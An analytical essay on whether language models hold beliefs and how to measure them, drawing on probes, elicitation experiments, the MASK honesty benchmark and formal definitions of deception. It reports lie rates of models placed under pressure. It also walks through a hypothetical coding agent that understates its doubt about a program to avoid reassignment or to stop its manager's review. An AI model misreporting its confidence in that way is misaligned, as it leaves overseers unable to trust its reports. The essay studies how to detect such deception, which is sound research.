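Some cases may also be easy to rank. Any sensible reader will think a 75-year-old with diabetes is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy 25-year-old, and will be more willing to screen the older patient. If most pairs were like this, *z* might describe how ill the patient looks on paper rather than anything particular to the model. One check would be to predict one model's choices from another model's stated probabilities. If these predicted the choices as well as the model's own stated probabilities did, *z* would describe the case rather than that model's particular belief.

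Even perfect prediction of a model's answers might not mean that the model has beliefs. A simple risk calculator could produce all 16 answers from one number per patient, and few people would say that it believed the patient was ill. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. An interpretationist would require less, but might still want the same number to explain a wider range of behaviour than answers to 16 prompts.

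### Whose belief is it?

To find out how much a model's beliefs depend on what it has already written, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each area without asking them for a probability. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning per case, gave each piece to five instances, and asked each instance for a probability. On average, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the instance was given.

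Suppose a model's stated probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If half the variance comes from differences in the reasoning, instances that follow the same reasoning will still disagree, with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

Smolin and Wilder repeated the experiment with all 16 prompts and found that stated probabilities and choices generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. This partly answers the worry about easy cases, since the patient is the same in both comparisons.

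These results complicate any test that takes a probability from one instance and a choice from another. One instance might focus on the patient's age and conclude that the chance of illness is 35 per cent. Another might focus on her normal blood pressure, conclude that the chance is 15 per cent, and turn down a test that is worth ordering only if the chance is above 25 per cent. Each acts consistently on its own conclusion, as two doctors can when they read the same file and disagree. The second instance's choice may even help an observer who already knows the first one's probability to identify which patients are ill, just as a second doctor's opinion would. Yamin and colleagues' test would count this extra information as a failure.

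Whether the disagreement is a contradiction depends on who or what has the beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates. One is the model, the fixed set of numbers, or *weights*, that training produced. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this candidate partly because the weights don't change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Another is the computer running the model, but one conversation may move between computers in different places, and each computer may handle many conversations at once. Most philosophers who have written on the question prefer something like the instance, whichever computers it runs on.

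Beckmann and Butlin base their case for the instance on how models work. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every word or piece of a word and uses them to compute later ones. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found that its internal state represented "rabbit" before it had written the first word of the new line. An instance can therefore carry something like a plan that does not yet appear in its text. Another instance of the same model that reads the same text rebuilds almost exactly the same stored results. Smolin and Wilder's five instances with a shared piece of reasoning therefore started in nearly the same internal state and diverged only afterwards.

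Beckmann and Butlin also propose that the believer might be a *persona*, a stable character with broadly consistent beliefs, values and traits. Developers train models to behave by default as a helpful assistant, but a conversation can draw a model into a different character. In a small experiment, they gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then kept the text the same but shifted the stored results for the model's earlier replies towards the assistant persona. After this change, it called itself a language model all ten times.

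If the believer is a persona that exists across all of a model's conversations, the instances that gave 35 and 15 per cent were probably the same believer, because a kidney-screening prompt is unlikely to draw a model out of its assistant persona. That believer is wavering, like the football fan on her way home. If each instance is a separate believer, the two disagree and neither contradicts itself. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle which description is right, and their results give some support to both. Instances with different reasoning still predicted each other's answers fairly well, though usually less well than instances with the same reasoning.

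To detect a contradiction between one agent's stated belief and its choice, a researcher can give two instances of the agent the same reasoning, then ask one for a probability and the other for a choice. The reasoning should not contain a number, or both instances may just copy it.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers can study a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They can record its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and change any of them to see what happens. A *probe* is a small separate program trained to infer something from the activations alone, such as whether the sentence the model is reading is true. This is rather like trying to tell from a brain scan whether someone believes what she has just heard.

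Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend this approach because bets and scoring rules work badly on something that can't be paid. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, though this argument has weakened as more models act through tools. They propose looking for an internal mark that a model uses to distinguish true sentences from false ones, or likely ones from unlikely ones. To count as a belief, the mark should meet the requirements of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each to a reasonable degree.

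Accuracy means that the mark should usually be right about facts the model should have learned, since otherwise it can't help explain why the model performs so well. But a probe can score highly by detecting something that only correlates with truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences that did, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even after they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

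A probe that rates "Paris is the capital of France" as true should rate its negation as false. Coherence requires this, and also requires similar results for sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but it must be either even or odd. Coherence isn't sufficient by itself, because other properties, such as being true in some fictional world, have the same logical structure as truth, and a probe that detects one of them could be perfectly coherent.

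Uniformity requires the same mark to work for different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers or patients. This matters a great deal in cases like kidney screening, because researchers can train a probe on settled facts but can't look up what probability a model ought to give a particular patient. They have to rely on the probe working as it did on the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that models can represent truth differently even for positive and negative sentences about cities. Beckmann and Butlin describe a more recent finding by Lampinen and colleagues that the pattern for truth can also change with the persona, so a probe trained on the usual assistant might misread the same model in another character. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity largely because it makes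 beliefs possible for us to find, and a model could still be said to have beliefs if it kept track of the truth in several different ways.

The requirement of use makes behaviour relevant again, because the model must rely on the mark when it works out what to write. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model has to advise someone whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. A researcher then changes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they resemble those for a false sentence. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the mark was guiding its advice. The test is harder to apply than it sounds, because what a true belief leads a model to write depends on the model's goal.

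### Errors that a probe finds and the model doesn't mention

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, show that a probe can do very well without meeting the requirement of use. They gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a mistake in the model's earlier working, such as adding 1 to a result or multiplying it by 10. They then used probes to detect from the activations whether the working contained a mistake. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.98 for every model, and above 0.91 on kinds of mistake that were missing from their training.

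The models showed almost no sign of this in their words. The standard models never expressed doubt in their answers. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the scores clustered at the top and bottom of the scale, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low scores.

The probes' results barely predicted which mistakes would make the final answer wrong, with scores between 0.47 and 0.53. When the researchers had a model redo the faulty step, the probe flagged a mistake in 32 to 39 per cent of cases instead of nearly all of them, but the answers did not improve to match. Goel and colleagues conclude only that the activations contain information about the mistakes, not that the models use it. Their paper's title suggests that the models knew about the mistakes and failed to say so, but I think "knowing" is too strong for information that seems to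 affect neither what a model says nor what it does.

The evidence that the information has no effect is weaker than the evidence that it is present. The standard models solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the problems without a planted mistake, so there were few right answers that a mistake could spoil, and few chances to test whether the probe predicted that effect. These models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' stated probabilities were worse guides to their other answers, so a larger model might report more of what a probe can find.

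### Are these measurements of belief at all?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who describe a model as 75 per cent confident usually mean it literally, as a claim about a state that helps cause the model's behaviour. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have degrees of belief, the usual methods may not measure them.

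A model's stated probability depends partly on chance, because the model picks each word at random, with likelier words picked more often. Asking many times and looking at the spread of answers helps, but the spread also depends on a setting called *temperature*. The lower the temperature, the more strongly the model favours likely words. For example, a model choosing between two names for the director of *Fight Club* might pick David Fincher 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. It would then pick him 84 per cent of the time at 0.5 and 60 per cent at 2, although its weights, and presumably its beliefs, are the same. Keeling and Street suggest that 1, the usual value in training, may be the natural setting, but they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should equal a degree of belief.

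Reading the next-word probabilities directly avoids the lottery, but it gives probabilities for words rather than claims. If a model gives "Yes" 70 per cent and "probably" 12 per cent, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of belief that Fincher directed the film. Rewording the question can change both figures.

Smolin and Wilder's method deals with part of this. They set the temperature to 1, treat each answer as noisy evidence of the belief, and combine answers to differently worded prompts. They also provide evidence of consistent choices, which Keeling and Street found missing from the research they reviewed. This may be enough evidence for someone who takes degrees of belief to be a summary of an agent's choices. But Keeling and Street are asking about a state inside the model that causes its choices, and a number can predict those choices without corresponding to any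 such state.

Probes measure a model's internal states, but Keeling and Street point out that the state a probe detects need not be a belief. If a model somehow wanted true sentences to be true more strongly than it wanted false ones to be true, a probe could tell the two apart by detecting that desire. Separating true sentences from false ones also doesn't show that the model represents anything as 30 per cent likely.

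An experiment could combine the two approaches by inferring the latent belief for many patients from a model's answers, training a probe to find it in the activations, and then changing the activations to make a patient seem more likely to be ill. If the stated probability and the readiness to screen both rose by the amounts that a single higher *z* predicts, that would be good evidence that one internal state produces both the words and the choices. If only the stated probability rose, the model would have at least two such states, even if one number had predicted its earlier answers well.

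## When a model's words and choices disagree, is it lying, mistaken or after something else?

Few people who rely on a model can alter its activations to see what changes. When its words and choices conflict, the rest have to work out why from those alone. Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. The agent finishes a program and tells its manager that it is 98 per cent sure the program works. If the program fails after release, the company loses 10 units. Before the release, the agent chooses to spend 1 unit on another test, which would catch any fault in time to fix it for free.

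As with the umbrella, the test is worth running only if the chance of failure is high enough, here above 10 per cent. At the 2 per cent that the agent's report implies, releasing the program untested would lose 0.2 units on average, so the agent has given up 1 unit to save 0.2. Either it thinks failure is at least five times as likely as it says, or it counts a failure as at least 50 times as bad as running a test. If the test caught only half of all faults, the agent would have to put the chance of failure at 20 per cent or more, or count a failure as at least 100 times as bad.

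Parikh attributed such a conflict to irrationality, deception or ignorance of the language, but his observer already knew that the speaker wanted to stay dry. Nobody knows exactly what the coding agent wants, and it may also use information when it acts that it doesn't use when it answers questions.

### Does the agent doubt its program or mind failure more?

An observer can start by varying the stakes. If a failure costs only half a unit, an agent that takes this cost at face value wouldn't pay 1 unit for a retest, even if it were certain that the program was broken. An agent that retests anyway probably isn't weighing costs. It may have picked up the habit of testing before every release from the programmers' work it was trained on.

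Suppose the agent does respond to the stakes, and buys the test at any price up to 1.5 units. An agent that puts the chance of failure at 15 per cent and accepts the stated loss of 10 would do this, because 0.15 × 10 is 1.5. So would an agent that puts the chance at 2 per cent but counts failure as a loss of 75. Doubling the losses wouldn't distinguish the two, since both would then pay up to 3 units. As with Ann's and Beth's bets, the choices show only the product of the probability and the value.

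To separate the two, the observer needs a risk whose size the agent doesn't have to judge. He could give the agent a program that certainly works, tell it that a random process has put a fault into 2 of every 100 copies, and offer the same test before it releases one copy. An agent that accepts that a failure costs 10 units will pay at most 0.2 units for the test, while one that counts a failure as costing 75 will still pay up to 1.5.

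Smolin and Wilder's prompts suggest another way. Giving up 1 unit to save 10 is the same as their bet that wins 9 or loses 1, so the observer can replace the payoffs with their matching instruction to act whenever the probability is at least 10 per cent. Under that instruction, an agent with 2 per cent doubt should release the program however much it minds failure, while an agent with 15 per cent doubt should retest. But the agent may just apply the rule to the 2 per cent it reported, whatever its actual doubt.

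### Preferences that change with the situation

These tests assume that the agent minds failure equally in all of them. *Alignment Revisited* gives some reason to doubt this. It put 23 general questions, in ten wordings each, to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find out which principles they favoured, then had them choose in concrete situations. If a model endorsed a principle in nine of the ten wordings but followed it in only half the situations, the gap would be 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT and 0.36 for Gemini. For GPT it ranged from 0.20 on questions of fairness to 0.62 on questions of reciprocity. The paper left Claude out of the comparison because it declined to take a side on 84 per cent of the general questions, although it did choose in concrete situations.

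In one of the situations, a colleague who contributes 5 per cent less than everyone else insists on equal bonuses. GPT had endorsed pay according to contribution, and it attributed the colleague's demand to self-interest. When the prompt said "you" instead of "your colleague", GPT chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure. A coding agent might likewise judge a failure in its own program more harshly, or more leniently, than the same failure in someone else's.

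The averages probably overstate how much preferences shift, because some of the gaps aren't inconsistencies. GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to avoid five, but not into two people. Someone can accept one death to save five without having decided about two deaths. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the answer is a belief about people rather than a preference.

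Comparisons that change a single detail are better evidence. When the researchers told GPT it was Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, it chose a very attractive woman over one who earned more. As Kate, with the same looks and income, it chose the man who earned more. GPT may only have been predicting what a woman like Kate would typically want, but the role still changed the choice. When the researchers asked for its reasons, its answer was about compatibility and didn't mention gender.

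An observer should therefore keep the coding agent's role the same when he offers it the copies with a known 2 per cent risk. An agent that is "the engineer responsible" in one prompt and "a reviewer" in the other might pay different amounts even if its beliefs haven't changed. He also can't rely on asking the agent why it retested, since it may give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

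### What the agent means by 98 per cent

People often say they are 98 per cent sure when they just mean very sure, and a model trained on what people write may do the same. The observer can ask for the same belief in other forms, such as how many of 100 programs like this one would fail, or whether a failure is more likely than rolling a 1 on a ten-sided die. If the agent says that 12 in 100 would fail and that a failure is more likely than rolling a 1, the problem is how it uses percentages. If it says that 2 in 100 would fail and that rolling a 1 is more likely, it expresses the same small doubt in each form, and the observer has to look for another cause.

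He should also check what the agent means by "works". It may be 98 per cent sure that the program meets the written specification, but only 85 per cent sure that it will handle whatever customers do with it. If it reports the first figure but decides to retest because of the second, both the report and the decision can be right. Asking about each separately would show whether this explains the mismatch.

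### A doubt that only affects some choices

People can have information and still be unable to use it when they need it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks him to name the person in 23-H, he groans and scratches his head. We can't explain both reactions by saying that he does or doesn't believe she lives there.

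Elga and Rayo use an *access table* for such cases. Each row pairs an *elicitation condition*, their term for a choice situation, with the information that the agent can use immediately in that situation. The coding agent's table might look like this:

| Situation | Information it can use | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Its manager asks how sure it is | The program passed all 40 tests | 2% |
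| It decides whether to release | The program passed all 40 tests, but none of them used an empty file | 15% |

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop this into a decision theory. They represent an agent's state of mind by a family of probability assignments, one for each choice situation. The agent maximises expected utility using the assignment for its current situation. On this account, the coding agent's report and its retest are each reasonable given the information it can use at the time, but no single degree of belief explains both.

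Elga and Rayo argue that it isn't enough to call the agent confused. In their example, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist to draw a fat man with no beard, and a second witness does the reverse. Both are confused about the beard, but knowing this doesn't help the police to predict what either will do. Similarly, a coding agent that says it is 85 per cent sure and then releases the program untested is no more consistent than one that says 98 and retests, but a company that lets its agents decide on releases would much rather have the one that retests.

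An access table could fit any behavior if every prompt had its own row. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to account for the agent's choices but coarse enough to be systematic. If such a table explains this agent, the agent should also sound confident when it writes a status report or answers a customer's email, and act doubtful when it decides whether to offer a refund guarantee. If its confidence varies from one email to the next, the table only lists what the agent did.

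To test whether missing information explains the agent's report, the observer can supply it in the question. He tells the agent that none of the tests used an empty file and asks again how sure it is. If the agent lowers its figure to 85 per cent, its first answer probably didn't take this into account. But it may also have taken the reminder as a hint to sound less confident, so he should give another instance an irrelevant reminder, such as that nobody ran the tests on a Sunday. If missing information is the explanation, only the relevant reminder should lower the figure.

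A reminder may fail even when the agent's problem is with information. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses Bjerring and Tang's objection that someone can see that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third, without seeing that the first entails the third. Elga and Rayo's theory can't allow this within a single row, because the probabilities in each row are coherent, so anyone with access to the first two facts has access to the last. The paper argues that such cases are better explained by how a mind processes its information. It describes a machine that takes two formulas at a time and checks whether one entails the other. This machine can get the two easy cases right and the harder one wrong without having two separate sets of beliefs.

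The coding agent may be more like this machine than like Jack. When its manager asks how sure it is, it may have everything it needs in its context window, including the list of tests and a note that customers sometimes upload empty files, but fail to connect them. Repeating either fact would then do little to change its answer. Letting it reason for longer before it answers might lower its stated confidence to 85 per cent.

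### Instructions and reasons to mislead

Developers usually place a *system prompt* before the conversation, containing instructions that the user may never see. If the coding agent's system prompt requires a second test before every release, the retest is not evidence of doubt. If it requires status reports to sound confident, the reported 98 per cent is poor evidence of confidence. The observer can delete each instruction in turn and see whether the report or the retest changes. A rule learned in training is harder to detect because it isn't in the prompt to delete. But the offer to prevent a loss of half a unit for 1 unit may expose a rule about testing, because an agent that accepts ends up worse off even if the loss was certain.

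The agent may also be misreporting its doubt on purpose. Perhaps it puts the chance of failure at 15 per cent but says 2 because its manager would otherwise give the job to another agent. The observer can remove the reason to mislead, for example by asking once the job can no longer be reassigned. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines intention in a way that suggests a more precise test. An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already come about. Suppose the observer thinks the agent said 2 per cent to stop its manager from reviewing the program. He can tell another instance, before it reports, that the manager has already decided against a review. If this instance says 15 per cent, the lower figure was probably meant to influence the manager.

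If the agent still says 98, it may have another reason to mislead, or none. The observer can only remove the motives he has thought of. A mismatch can also have more than one cause at once, such as an instruction to sound confident and a strong dislike of failure.

### Belief as acting as if one knew

Whether the agent lied depends on what it believed, and researchers define this in different ways. Ward and colleagues use only behaviour, to avoid the dispute about whether AI systems have minds. By their definition, an agent believes a proposition if both of these hold:

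1. It acts as though it knows that the proposition is true.
2. It would have acted differently if it had known that the proposition was false.

To apply the definition, they compare what the agent does with what it would do if it could observe whether the proposition was true. Their example is a war game between a signaller, who has a 90 per cent chance of being strong, and an opponent who can't see whether he is. The signaller defends or retreats, and the opponent then decides whether to attack. The opponent gains by attacking a weak signaller and by leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gains 2 if he isn't attacked, and a further 1 if he defends when strong or retreats when weak.

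In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only those who retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating. Since nobody retreats, the opponent never attacks, just as he wouldn't if he knew that the signaller was strong. If he knew that the signaller was weak, he would attack. So he believes that the signaller is strong, although the probability is only 90 per cent. Ward and colleagues call this acceptance, in roughly Cohen's sense of treating something as true when one acts.

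They then say that one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intends to bring about the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. A weak signaller who defends meets all three conditions. The last condition excludes honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in, but believes the call, misleads the player without deceiving him. The first condition excludes accidents, such as noise on the line that garbles an honest message between two submarines.

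### Belief as the answer to a neutral question

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief from its words, as the answer it gives to a factual question when it is not under direct pressure to lie or deceive, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A lie is a statement that differs from this belief and is intended to make the receiver accept it as true. A model can therefore be honest while holding false beliefs, and extensive knowledge does not rule out lying.

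MASK, a benchmark for comparing models, contains 1,500 examples. Each has a proposition, such as that the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent, the correct answer, and a human-written prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. Separately, the researchers ask the model a neutral question three times, and add two related questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the subject and don't count anything it says about it as a lie. Another language model then works out what each answer implies about the proposition, and a program compares the results. The researchers' own labels for 150 examples matched the automatic verdict 86.4 per cent of the time.

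The study tested 30 models. Among the ten best-known, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 45 per cent. Models also evaded the question, so none of those charted openly stated its belief in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, more computing power in training went with more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but less honesty (–0.60).

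Newer models score much higher on the MASK leaderboard, which measures how often models don't lie on 500 unpublished examples. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95 per cent, according to Scale Labs' *MASK* page. The highest score there is 96 per cent, the same as on Scale AI's *MASK* page in September 2025. But a model also gets credit for evasive answers and for cases where it has no clear belief, which together make up about 25 to 35 per cent of the total, according to Scale Labs. If such cases made up 30 per cent of the total, a model that scored 96 per cent would have stated its belief in only 66 per cent of the examples.

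MASK does not separate lying from following instructions, so a model can be counted as lying because it did what it was told. In most categories, 15 to 25 per cent of the pressure prompts directly ask the model to contradict what it believes, and in the disinformation category about half do. Ren and colleagues build the intention to mislead into the scenarios and don't check whether the model has it. That makes sense if the aim is to protect readers of the press statement, who are misled whatever the model's motive.

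The researchers did look at motives in a separate experiment, measuring how much each model valued honesty from its choices between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or forging a supervisor's signature. Models that valued honesty more lied less, with a correlation of about –0.5 when the researchers counted all the examples. So a model's willingness to lie seems to depend partly on its preferences. It also depends on instructions. Adding a line to the system prompt asking for honest answers raised Llama 2 7B's score by 12 points.

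Ren and colleagues also tried removing the reason to lie. After each of GPT-4o's answers to the pressure prompts, they took the model out of its role and asked whether it had been honest. Its replies to this question agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6 per cent of the cases where it had clearly lied or told the truth. This is evidence that the model can recognise its false statements afterwards. But the follow-up is another neutral question, so the two results would agree to some extent even if neutral questions were a poor guide to what the model acts on.

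### The same agent, honest and not

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the coding agent doesn't believe that its program works, because if it had known that the program worked, it would have saved the unit it spent on the test. Suppose it also reported 98 per cent so that its manager would skip his own review, and the manager now believes that the program works. The agent has deceived him about this if the program has a fault, but not if it works, even though the agent said the same thing for the same reason in both cases.

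MASK would give the opposite verdict if the agent also says 98 per cent when asked neutrally. The agent is then honest because its statement matches its belief, and the retest makes no difference. If the agent says 85 per cent when asked neutrally, the report was a lie. To detect this, a researcher would have to make the chance of failure the proposition being tested, because MASK might otherwise classify both answers as the belief that the program works.

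The verdicts also differ across possible causes:

| What lies behind the retest | Neutral answer | Does it believe the program works? (Ward and colleagues) | Is its report of 98% a lie? (MASK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% doubt, but it counts failure as a loss of 75 | 98% | No | No |
| 15% doubt that affects its decisions but not its answers | 98% | No | No |
| 15% doubt that it hides from its manager | 85% | No | Yes |
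| 15% doubt that it hides from everyone | 98% | No | No |

In the first row, the agent has told the truth about its doubt, but Ward and colleagues' definition still implies that it doesn't believe the program works. If it hoped that its report would spare its manager a pointless review, and the program happens to be faulty, it meets their conditions for deception, though few people would call it that. This happens because their definition doesn't allow for degrees of belief, which they acknowledge may make it less precise. Whether the agent counts as believing that the program works also depends on the price of the test. If the test cost 2 units, the same agent, with the same 2 per cent doubt, would release the program without testing it. It would then count as believing that the program works, as long as it would have acted differently had it known of a fault.

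MASK makes the opposite error in the last row. An agent that can't tell a researcher's neutral question from a question its manager asks may give both the same false answer. Three identical answers and two consistent ones would then show only that it lies consistently. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK assumes models have beliefs that questions can bring out, and say their own results help support such tests. For the most capable models, stated probabilities predicted choices well. But nothing in their prompts gave the models a reason to mislead anyone, so the results are weaker evidence about models that have such a reason.

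MASK can also count a statement as a lie when the model has only failed to use what it knows. Suppose the agent remembers the empty files and says 85 per cent when a researcher asks a neutral question, but doesn't think of them while writing a cheerful status report. Its two answers differ, as a liar's would. To distinguish the two cases, the observer would need to repeat the reminder about the empty files in the prompt for the status report. An agent that had only forgotten the files should now report 85 per cent, while one that wanted to mislead its manager has no reason to change its answer.

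Thormann (2026) argues that definitions based on behaviour don't separate deception well from error, and that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from outside. He therefore wants researchers to study a model's internal mechanisms as well. A probe might find the coding agent's hidden doubt, though researchers would still have to show that the agent was using it. In the last row of the table, the retest is the only outward sign that the agent doubts its program. If the agent skipped the retest to hide its doubt, its words and choice would agree, and an observer looking only for mismatches would have no reason to investigate.
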